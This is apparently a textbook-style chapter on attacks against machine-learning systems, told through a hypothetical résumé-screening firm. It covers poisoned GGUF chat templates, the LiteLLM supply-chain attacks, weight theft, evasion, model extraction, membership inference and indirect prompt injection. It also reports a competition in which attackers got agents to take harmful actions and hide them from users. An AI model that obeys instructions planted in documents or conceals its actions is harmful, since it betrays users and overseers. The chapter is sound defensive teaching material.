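GGUF, a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers, can hold the weights and the chat template in one file. In November 2026, the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of them had Windows malware after the weights, where loaders never read. On 26 November, the uploader changed their templates so that the models began every reply with a command to unpack and run the malware. The other three models gave coding agents instructions to download and run a script whenever a user typed "What is".

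These attacks work only if a person or an agent runs the command in the model's reply. At the screening firm, a malicious template could do harm without any command. Whenever a résumé contained the seller's certificate, the template could add text to the prompt calling the applicant outstanding, and the model would probably raise the score. The effect would be the same as a backdoor learned in training, but the weights would match the original, so examining them would not reveal the attack.

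Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* points out that anyone who reads a template can spot an added condition, but that people don't yet treat templates as security-relevant code. Unlike most machine learning threats, this one has an easy, conventional fix. The firm using the template should put it under version control and require a second engineer to approve changes.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

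A model also needs software libraries, which usually depend on other libraries. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. The screening firm runs its own model but might still have LiteLLM installed because another tool needs it.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon, a research scientist, discovered the attack because the package severely disrupted his computer. The malware stole passwords and access keys. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source repository, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it. The attackers had probably got in through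 Trivy, a security scanner they had compromised five days earlier. In August, researchers linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

LiteLLM's maintainers then announced a new release process with a separate release repository. On 21 October, attackers used the official process to publish another malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attackers had apparently stolen three engineers' GitHub access tokens. They used one account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the packages.

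The new version of LiteLLM, which contained malware, was on PyPI for 104 minutes. At the package's usual rate of about 23 million downloads a week, it would have been downloaded roughly 240,000 times in that period, though many of those downloads would have been of older versions. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

The October attack shows that separation of duties can fail when one attacker has several people's tokens and can act as all of them. An approval is more trustworthy if the engineer has to touch a physical security key to give it.

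Other ordinary controls would have worked well here. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the PyTorchKR forum, explains that the PyPI attack affected people who installed LiteLLM during those hours without pinning the version. The firm can pin every library to an exact version and hash, and wait a week or so before adopting a new version, except for urgent security fixes. The firm's isolated training machine also makes it hard for malware to send anything out.

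Pinning a package's source also matters. In late 2022, as Smith and Ingram recount, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's test versions needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own server, but the installation program preferred PyPI, so the attacker did not have to break into PyTorch to get the package installed.

### Signing a model

A digital signature lets the firm check that the model it received is the one the publisher released. For a whole model folder, it works like this:

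1. The publisher computes a hash *hᵢ* of every file, including the configuration, tokeniser, template and code.
2. The publisher writes the file names and hashes in a list, *m*.
3. The publisher signs the list with a private key, *s* = Sign(*k*_private, *m*), and releases *m* and *s* with the model.
4. The firm checks that Verify(*k*_public, *m*, *s*) is true, using a public key that it got from a source it trusts.
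5. The firm hashes the files it received and rejects the folder if any hash differs from *hᵢ*, or if any file is missing or extra.
6. The firm loads the model from a copy that nobody can alter after the check.

The publisher signs a short list of file hashes instead of many gigabytes of weights, and a change to any listed file still shows up. The firm also has to check for files that aren't on the list, because the loader might run one of them. It has to do these checks before loading the model, because opening a pickle file can run code inside it. It also has to check the same copy that it loads. In one of Siddiq and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker replaces a model in a local cache, so later loads run the attacker's version even though the original on the hub is clean.

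The Open Source Security Foundation maintains a free tool for signing models this way. A publisher can use a short-lived certificate tied to an account or an automated release process instead of a long-lived private key. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the account or process.

A valid signature proves that someone with control of the key signed this exact list and that the files have not changed since, but it does not prove that the files are safe. LiteLLM's official release process signed the malicious October version. The attackers uploaded the March package themselves, however, so a check that required a signature from the official process could have rejected it.

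A signature also does not show that the signer is the right one. The account behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its files, and the signature would have been valid for that account. The firm therefore needs a rule specifying which publisher's signature to accept. Even with that rule, the firm could accept backdoored weights if the expected publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data and signed the result.

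### Bills of materials and build records

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, with their versions, suppliers and usually their hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for these lists, also have fields for models and datasets. For the screening model, the list would include:

- the downloaded model, with its publisher, exact version and hash
- the datasets used for fine-tuning and testing, with their hashes
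- the tokeniser and chat template
- PyTorch and every other library, including those that other libraries brought in

The list is most useful when a component is found to be compromised. After the October attack, a firm with such a list could have searched it for LiteLLM 1.107.0, instead of searching every machine, and known within minutes which systems to isolate and which passwords to change.

A bill of materials does not prove that the components are safe or that the list is complete. A scanner can find the libraries installed on a machine, but it cannot read the names of the training datasets from a file of weights. For those, the firm has to rely on what the publisher discloses, which may be nothing. Downloaded code can also fetch more code later. Siddiq and colleagues ran a code checker on Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and it reported 4,415 downloads of code without an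 integrity check. These possible flaws are unconfirmed, but each could bring in components that are not on any list.

For ordinary software, the build system writes and signs a build record, which states which source code it used and what it did with that code. In the October attack, the record for LiteLLM's container image (a package with everything the program needs to run) listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, but the real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. A person could easily overlook the difference, but an automatic rule that accepted only the exact name would have rejected the image despite its official origin.

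For a model, the record should include the dataset, starting model, code and settings described in the previous section. The training platform should write and sign it, so that a dishonest engineer cannot leave out the extra weight given to two favoured applicants. An outsider usually cannot confirm the record by retraining the model and comparing hashes, because repeated runs rarely match exactly.

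### Who might steal the weights

If someone stole the screening firm's weights, the certificate seller could test thousands of invented résumés in private to learn what raises a score. The thief could also look for traces of past applicants' personal data. The weights of a leading AI company's model are worth far more, because whoever has them can use the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a report from an American research organisation on this kind of theft, defines five levels of attacker and a security level meant to stop each.

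| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, regular updates, access control |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, a software inventory, two independent layers of security |
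| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, build records for all software, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, of which only five are specific to AI. Two of those five involve copying a model through its answers. The rest are threats that banks and defence contractors also face, including stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND recommends starting with basics such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems. Attackers can still exploit a gap in one area even if protection in another is strong.

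The important step for the screening firm is from level 2 to level 3, because level 2 does not cover insiders and so would not stop an engineer paid by the seller. The firm could let engineers run the model through a program that returns scores but never the weights, and require two people to approve any copy of the weights.

The ratings come from interviews with about 30 experts, not from tests, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought level 3 would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024.

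RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. The true number of thefts could be higher, because many of the experts with a national security background said that most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The LiteLLM malware collected cloud passwords and keys, and a thief with the right ones could download a company's models.

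### Large files and small ones

One of RAND's measures works better for weights than for most secrets. A model server has to send out only short answers, so its owner can limit how much data leaves it. Copying a file takes

time = 8 × size in bytes / limit in bits per second

At a limit of one million bits per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 185 days. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each is 14 gigabytes and would take 31 hours. But the screening firm started from a public model, and fine-tuning may have changed only 1% of the weights. If so, a thief could download the rest from the hub and steal only the changed 140 megabytes, which would take 19 minutes. Even for large models, some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be ineffective or would interfere with normal use.

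### Weights in memory

Encryption and hashes protect the stored file, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to use them. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu et al., 2024) reviews attacks on models while they are running. A program that shares hardware with the model may infer some of the weights from signals such as timing or power use. In another attack, Rowhammer, a program reads one part of memory so often that bits flip in the neighbouring part. If that part holds weights, the model can start to give wrong answers, even though the file on disk still matches its signature.

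Confidential computing, where the processor keeps data encrypted in memory, makes it harder for other software to read the weights. RAND's experts strongly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. A simpler option for the screening firm is to rent a server that it does not share with other customers. The firm can also score the same few hundred stored applications every day and reload the model if any score changes unexpectedly.

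## Threats to a model in use

The certificate seller could attack the model through the careers site without touching the firm's data, code or model files. Anyone can submit an application there and see the response. NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) calls this query access. It is enough for many attacks on a running model, and each request can look like ordinary use.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that makes a trained model give the wrong output. The attacker starts with a real input x and looks for the smallest change δ that produces the answer t:

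minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. In a picture, a small change is one that people don't notice. In a résumé, it is one that would not alter a recruiter's opinion of the applicant.

Suppose a much simpler screening model measured four things about a résumé, each from 0 to 1: how closely the wording matches the job advertisement (x₁), how many skills it lists (x₂), its length (x₃) and the gaps between jobs (x₄). It computes

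score = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 1.5x₄

and the firm interviews anyone who scores at least 0.8. An applicant with measurements of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.4. If the applicant can change each measurement by at most ε, the best plan is to raise the two with positive weights and lower the two with negative weights. This adds ε(2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 5ε to the score, so ε = 0.08 is enough. The measurements become 0.48, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.32, and the score doubles to 0.8.

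A model with more inputs is easier to fool this way because the small gains add up. With 1,000 measurements and the same average absolute weight of 1.25, ε would be 0.4/1,250, or 0.00032. An image has far more than 1,000 pixels. In a neural network, the effect of each input depends on the others, so the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each input.

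Text is harder to attack because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and the altered text still has to make sense. Applicants also don't have the firm's weights. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient from the model's scores, or search for the boundary between yes and no using only its decisions. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Applicants get one answer each, perhaps weeks later, so they would do better to practise on a substitute model. Attacks can transfer from one model to another, and the firm's starting model is on a public hub.

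Real attackers may not need mathematics to fool a model. NIST describes an older study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent images it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The count excludes any pages that fooled the detector completely, because the analysts never saw them.

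The best-known defence is adversarial training. For each training example, the developer looks for the most damaging change within a set limit and trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ max L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ ), with each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The linear example suggests why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. An attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training favours smaller weights, and the model relies less on weak but real signals. Searching for the worst change at every step also makes training require much more computation.

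NIST names two other kinds of defence that have remained effective. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, and formal verification proves that no change to the input within a set limit alters the output. Smoothing also reduces accuracy, and formal verification takes a lot of computing. Many other defences have failed. In one study, researchers got past 13 of them with attacks tailored to them.

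The firm could train the model on several rewordings of each résumé, all labeled with the same outcome, and score each new résumé by averaging the model's scores for a few rewordings of it. This should make the model less sensitive to wording, though it guarantees nothing. It would also be fairer to honest applicants who don't know which words raise their scores.

### Model extraction

Someone who wants to practise on a substitute can build one from the target's own answers. The attacker sends inputs x₁ to xₙ, records the answers, and trains a copy g with weights v to minimise

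(1/n) Σ L( g(xᵢ; v), f(xᵢ; w) )

This is the training formula from the first section, with the firm's answers in place of the hiring outcomes. The attacker needs no real outcomes and can invent the applications.

An attacker who sees full scores can recover the four-measurement model from five of them. An application with every measurement at 0 gives the constant term, here 0, and setting one measurement at a time to 1 gives the four weights. If the attacker learns only whether each application gets an interview, the attack takes about 40 answers. The attacker starts with one application that succeeds and one that fails, and keeps halving the distance between them. Ten answers locate a point on the boundary to about a thousandth of the starting distance, and four such points determine the whole boundary. The attacker then knows only the ratios between the weights and the threshold, but these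 are enough to predict every decision.

A score with three decimal places can take about 1,000 values between 0 and 1, so it carries up to 10 bits of information, while a yes or no carries at most one. Scores also show how close a rejected application came to approval. If two rejected applications scored 0.79 and 0.10, an attacker who sees the scores knows to improve the first.

Nobody can recover a language model's billions of weights by solving a few equations, but an approximate copy of a model can still help an attacker. NIST mentions researchers who demonstrated this on the email protection system sold by the security company Proofpoint. They trained a shadow model of the system and used what they learned to evade the real one.

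The obvious control is to return less information. The screening firm has no reason to show applicants their scores, and it could show recruiters one of five bands instead of a score to three decimal places. Recruiters would lose the order within each band, but differences that small may mean little. An attacker would need more queries to copy the model, but could still train a copy from labels alone. A company that sells access to a chatbot can't limit its outputs as much, because its customers are paying for long, detailed answers.

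### Leakage of training data

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. A model tends to make smaller errors on records it trained on, but a small error alone is weak evidence. A conventional résumé, for example, is easy to predict even for a model that has not trained on it. The attack therefore compares the model's error on a record with the error expected if the model had not trained on that record.

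To find the expected error, the attacker trains reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without. If ℓ is the target model's error on the record, the attacker computes

Λ = p(ℓ | record in training data) / p(ℓ | record not in training data)

Suppose the reference models' errors on the record average 0.30 when they are trained with it and 0.50 when they are trained without it, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the firm's model has an error of 0.30 on the record, the likelihood ratio Λ is exp(2), or about 7.4. An employer who thought there was a 1% chance that an employee had applied through the firm would now put it at about 7%, so the employee still probably didn't apply.

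Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this attack at a scale that earlier researchers had found too expensive. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a collection of web text. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training document above a random one that was not in the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing.

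When the models trained on the text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with no consistent trend by model size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved one result by only 0.2%. But when Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The smaller dataset may explain some of that increase.

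*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the same attack lost much of its advantage when developers took standard steps against overfitting or adapted an existing model, and that these steps did not make the models less useful. When few of the candidate records were in the training data, many more of the attack's positive results were wrong. The attack's scores were still a reasonable way to rank records by risk.

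Based on these results, the screening firm lowers its risk by adapting an existing model, but raises it if it trains on a small dataset several times. The firm could run the attack on its own model to see which past applicants are most exposed, and stop training before the error on training records falls far below the error on other records.

A model can also leak training text by repeating it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a document and how well membership inference worked on it, so the firm would have to test for both. A model that returns only a score has little opportunity to repeat text, but it would have more if the firm also had it write summaries for recruiters.

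Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record. Let A be the training process, including random noise, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. For every set S of possible models, the strict definition requires

P( A(D) ∈ S ) ≤ exp(ε) × P( A(D′) ∈ S )

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, not the size of a change to an input. It keeps Λ below exp(ε). With ε = 1, the employer's 1% suspicion could rise to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the limit is 97%, which offers little protection, so calling a model "differentially private" means little without giving the value of ε.

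Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's effect on each training step and adding noise, which tends to lower accuracy. The guarantee also weakens for groups of records. For someone who applied three times, the bound is exp(3ε), or about 20 when ε = 1. NIST also mentions differential privacy as a proposed defence against poisoning, but for the certificate seller's 50 records the bound would be exp(50ε), which is far too large to help.

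### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction that the model follows. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in something the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a résumé. The screening firm mainly faces indirect injection, with the recruiter as the user and the applicant as the attacker.

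David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses a recruitment system as an example. The developer tells the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the CV, in which the applicant has hidden text telling the model to approve it. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and computes

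P( tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ )

This formula doesn't separate the firm's tokens from the applicant's. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, so the training makes the model more likely to ignore such instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C thinks there may never be an equally complete fix for language models.

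*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Participants could insert text in one place that a model would read while doing a job for a user, such as an email, a file or a web page. They had to make the model take a specific harmful action and, usually, hide it from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

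Attackers had the lowest success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and the highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They still succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been due to chance.

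Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. That is reasonable for an average attempt, but the average includes many failed experiments. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An applicant who has found or bought a text that works therefore has a much better chance than 0.5%.

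The competition tested models released in 2025, and at least one successor resisted attacks better. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because participants developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers kept repeating the competition through August 2026, so developers evidently don't regard the problem as solved.

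David C warns against relying on a list of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He recommends limiting what the system can do if an attack succeeds. When a model reads something from an outsider, it should have no more privileges than that outsider.

That rule is hard to apply to a résumé scorer, because the applicant's text has to influence the score even though the applicant should have no power to set it. The firm could make its text extractor pass on only what a recruiter would see, which would remove hidden instructions but not visible ones. It could also have the model fill in a fixed form, with entries such as years of experience, and use a separate program to score the form. An instruction in the résumé could still cause false entries, but it couldn't reach the scoring program, and a recruiter could check the entries against the résumé.

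### Manipulation through feedback

The certificate scheme needs only one round of retraining to work. If the firm retrains regularly, the feedback loop described earlier can strengthen the effect, because higher scores get more of the seller's applicants interviewed.

In the simple model used earlier, ten genuine applicants had the certificate and two succeeded, which gave a score of 0.2. Suppose the seller now sends 20 well-qualified applicants every quarter. The share that the firm interviews equals the current score, 80% of those interviewed succeed, and the firm retrains on all the records so far. On average, this happens:

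| Quarter | Score at the start | Seller's applicants interviewed | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 10.4 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 12.2 | 0.66 |

The seller pays for 20 applicants each time but gets three times as many records into the data in the fourth quarter as in the first. An alarm for score changes of more than 0.2 in a quarter would never go off, even though the score rises by 0.46 over the year. The firm should therefore compare each new model with both the previous model and one from a year earlier.

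The best-known real cases date from around 2016. That year, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within 24 hours because users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter. NIST notes that attackers in such cases relied on the models' continuous updates.

The loop can also do harm without an attacker. If the model wrongly gives low scores to people from one college, the firm interviews few of them and gets little evidence that the scores are wrong. Interviewing a small random sample of applicants, whatever their scores, would help with both problems. The seller's applicants could turn up in that sample, but raising their scores would not get more of them into it. Recruiters would have to do some interviews they would not have chosen.

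### When a wrong output becomes an action

A wrong score does limited damage as long as a recruiter decides what to do with it. The risk grows if the firm connects the model to its email, calendar and application database so that it can arrange interviews. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding program carries it out with the firm's permissions. An instruction in a résumé could then make the system email other applicants' files to a stranger.

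In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks of such systems into five categories, shown here with examples from the screening firm.

| Category | The risk | At the screening firm |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An agent that books interviews can read every mailbox |
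| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure | The system checks a calendar tool's permissions only at start-up, so an intruder who takes over the tool keeps its access |
| Behaviour | The agent acts unexpectedly, or an attacker manipulates it | Told to fill interview slots quickly, the agent invites whoever is free |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread failures | One agent writes a false summary and another sends a job offer based on it |
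| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | A log shows that the agent rejected someone but not which text led to it |

The categories overlap. The guidance puts prompt injection under behaviour, but the damage depends mostly on privilege. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. This is the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets a more privileged program to act for them.

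Least privilege, giving each user or program only the access its task requires, works well against injected instructions. The firm could allow its agent only to offer times from one calendar and to send one standard message to the address on the application it is reading. The worst result of an injected instruction would then be an interview for an applicant who didn't deserve one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend checking permissions at every request and issuing temporary credentials for sensitive actions.

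They want a human to approve any high-impact action, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Approval can easily become a formality if a recruiter has hundreds of requests to review. Participants in the competition also often got a model to do harm and then describe its work as normal. The approval screen should therefore show the recipient, message and attachments from the request itself, not the model's summary of them.

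According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the guidance makes more than 100 recommendations, none of them legally binding. The most restrictive is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would allow an agent to book a meeting room but not to reject job applicants, because their personal data and livelihoods are at stake. The agencies also recommend that organisations handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because an agent is still an IT system and faces many of the same threats.

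### Rate limits and monitoring

A rate limit restricts how often someone can use a system. If the firm accepts three applications a month from each person, one attacker would need almost 28 years to make 1,000 queries. With 100 false identities, the attacker would need a little over three months. The limit therefore depends on the firm's identity checks, and strict checks put off genuine applicants. A rate limit also doesn't stop an attack that someone has perfected on a substitute model and works the first time.

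Rate limits also protect availability. Some attacks use inputs that make a model perform an unusual amount of computation, so the firm should cap the length of a résumé and the computing time spent on it. It should also cap the number of actions an agent can take per task.

Monitoring can reveal an attack while the attacker is still practicing. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so a run of failed requests to a tool may be an early warning. The screening firm could also look for batches of applications that differ in only one detail, which might come from someone copying the model, though a patient attacker can space them out or vary the rest of the text. Monitoring is weakest against membership inference, because a single query about a real person looks just like an application.

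To investigate any of these attacks, the firm needs to log what the model received, what it returned and which tools it used. Those logs become a second collection of applicants' personal data, and they may contain injected instructions that are still dangerous if another model reads them. The firm should restrict access to the logs, delete them on a schedule, and make sure an agent can't edit the record of its own actions.

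## How machine learning controls are added to a security baseline

The screening firm already limits who can log in to its servers, keeps logs and scans for outdated software. Some of the defences in the earlier sections extend these controls, such as giving the model server its own account or searching the logs for batches of near-identical applications. Others, such as testing how much a certificate raises a score, have no real counterpart in an ordinary security programme. The firm needs a way to work out which existing controls are good enough, which need adjusting and what is missing.

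### Baselines and overlays

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. The two letters in each identifier give the family, so AC-06 is the sixth control in the access control family. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which is an optional extension of a control. For example, SA-11 covers testing by developers, and SA-11(02) adds threat modelling. Each entry has a requirement and a discussion, which explains the requirement but adds no further requirements. The requirement often contains blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, where the organisation fills in details such as how often to run a scan.

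A baseline is the set of ordinary controls that an organisation should already have. NIST has selected three baselines from its catalogue of controls, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. A moderate impact is serious but not severe or catastrophic. A leak of several thousand job applications would probably have a moderate impact.

An overlay is a set of additions and adjustments to a baseline for a particular kind of system. Let B be the baseline, A the set of added controls and t(c) the version of control c after any adjustment. An organisation that adopts the overlay then has to meet

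{ t(c) : c ∈ B ∪ A }

NIST's definition of an overlay is wider, because it also allows one that does not start from a baseline. The planned overlay for predictive AI starts from a baseline, and its January 2026 outline includes only controls that address risks specific to predictive AI. None of the outline's 59 entries covers backups or staff passwords, so a firm that used the overlay alone would have large gaps in its security.

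Overlays are older than the current interest in AI, and NIST lists earlier ones for industrial control systems and email. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, reusing the approach is practical because many organisations already implement SP 800-53 controls and have procedures for assessing them. In May 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, said "It's not a rip and replace," as reported in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

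### NIST's method

NIST develops the overlay in three steps:

1. It maps the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
2. It marks the controls that are already in the moderate baseline.
3. It tailors the controls to the use case.

The second step relies on NIST's assumption that the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline. The overlay can therefore include an enhancement without the control it extends. For instance, it includes SC-07(10), on preventing data from leaking out, but not SC-07, on protecting the system's boundary, because the organisation should already have SC-07 in place.

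NIST plans to revisit its assumption that organisations already have the baseline controls, and it asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls are in place. That seems wise, because a small recruitment firm may never have read SP 800-53. A "yes" in the baseline column means only that NIST expects the firm to have that control, so the firm should check each one before relying on the overlay.

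The outline gives eleven controls as worked examples and lists 48 more for possible inclusion. It identifies attacks by codes such as NISTAML.024, which are explained in the index by Vassilev and colleagues. The first two digits after the point show the kind of harm: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy and 05 for supply chain attacks. A third digit, if present, identifies the specific attack. The table explains the codes for the eleven examples.

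| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Attacks that NIST links to it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Model poisoning (.011), data poisoning (.013) |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Evasion (.022) |
| RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) |
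| SA-11(02), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | No | Data poisoning (.013), evasion (.022), supply chain attacks (.05, .051) |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Evasion (.022) |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat and vulnerability information | No | Evasion (.022) |
| SC-05(03), detection of denial of service | No | Model extraction (.031) |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | No | All privacy attacks (.03 to .034) |
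| SI-03(08), detecting unauthorised commands | No | Model poisoning (.026) |
| SI-04(02), automated real-time monitoring | Yes | Model extraction (.031) |

Model poisoning has more than one code because it can make a model useless, make it wrong in chosen cases, or arrive through a supplier.

Five of the eleven controls are in the baseline. The other six are enhancements of controls that NIST assumes the organisation already has, so none of the worked examples requires an entirely new kind of security work.

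### Loose links between attacks and controls

The links for SC-07(10) are the most convincing, because the control is meant to stop information from leaving the system and each of the privacy attacks extracts information about the model or its training data.

The link for SC-05(03) is harder to follow. This enhancement is about detecting denial of service, but NIST links it to model extraction. Energy-latency attacks (.014 in the index), which make a model use an unusual amount of computing power, look like a much closer match. NIST's discussion mentions "uncontrolled queries", which someone copying a model might send, but most of it concerns corrupted data and lost performance.

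RA-05 has a similar problem. A vulnerability scanner compares installed software with a list of known flaws, so it might find the outdated library that lets an intruder reach the training data, but it can't detect a poisoned résumé. The link from CM-04 to evasion is also weak, because NIST's discussion of CM-04 is about the side effects of an organisation's own configuration changes, whereas evasion depends on an attacker's input.

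In its discussion of SI-04(02), NIST expects automated monitoring to identify poisoning and evasion, but the only code it gives is for model extraction. This mismatch could mislead a firm that uses the codes to look up controls. If the screening firm looked up evasion, it would find CM-04, SA-11(02), SA-15(01) and SA-15(08), but not SI-04(02), which is the only one of the five that involves watching inputs as they arrive.

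Vassilev and colleagues have 15 codes for individual attacks on predictive AI, and five of them are missing from the examples: clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors, backdoor poisoning, energy-latency attacks and black-box evasion, where the attacker cannot see inside the model. Clean-label poisoning is the most important omission for the screening firm. The attacker adds records but does not control their labels, which is the certificate seller's position. The firm could still find CM-02 and RA-05 under targeted poisoning, but neither would stop the seller.

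The predictive part of the index also has no code for prompt injection, which appears only in the generative part. The closest example is SI-03(08), where NIST recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. An instruction in a résumé can be an ordinary English sentence, so this check would probably miss it. The firm needs the planned generative overlay for this threat.

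NIST calls the eleven controls illustrative and the list incomplete, so a public draft may fix these problems. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) also released a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy, which focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them. Comments are due by 18 December. If the codes change, NIST will have to update the mapping, and so will anyone who has copied it.

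### Three kinds of change

The baseline already requires least privilege (AC-06), so NIST keeps the requirement unchanged and extends the discussion to models and automated pipelines. It suggests giving training pipelines, model servers and monitoring agents their own identities, and limiting each account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

The screening firm could set up three accounts. The training account would read one approved version of the dataset and write new weights to a holding area. The serving account would read the released weights and the current application, and write a score. The monitoring account would read logs and scores but change nothing. An intruder who took over the public model server could then neither add training records nor replace the weights, both of which would be possible with one shared account.

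NIST expects permissions to change over a model's life, so the firm could also disable the training account between runs. None of this would affect the certificate seller, who needs only the access every applicant has.

**RA-05** has a parameter, left blank in the requirement, for how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST fills it with three occasions: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses based on its risk assessment. This leaves the parameter partly blank, and "significant" is open to interpretation.

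The firm could scan every week and whenever a library, model file or chat template changes. Leaving out templates because they are small would be a mistake. A weekly scan might have found October's malicious LiteLLM release on the firm's machines, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the installation.

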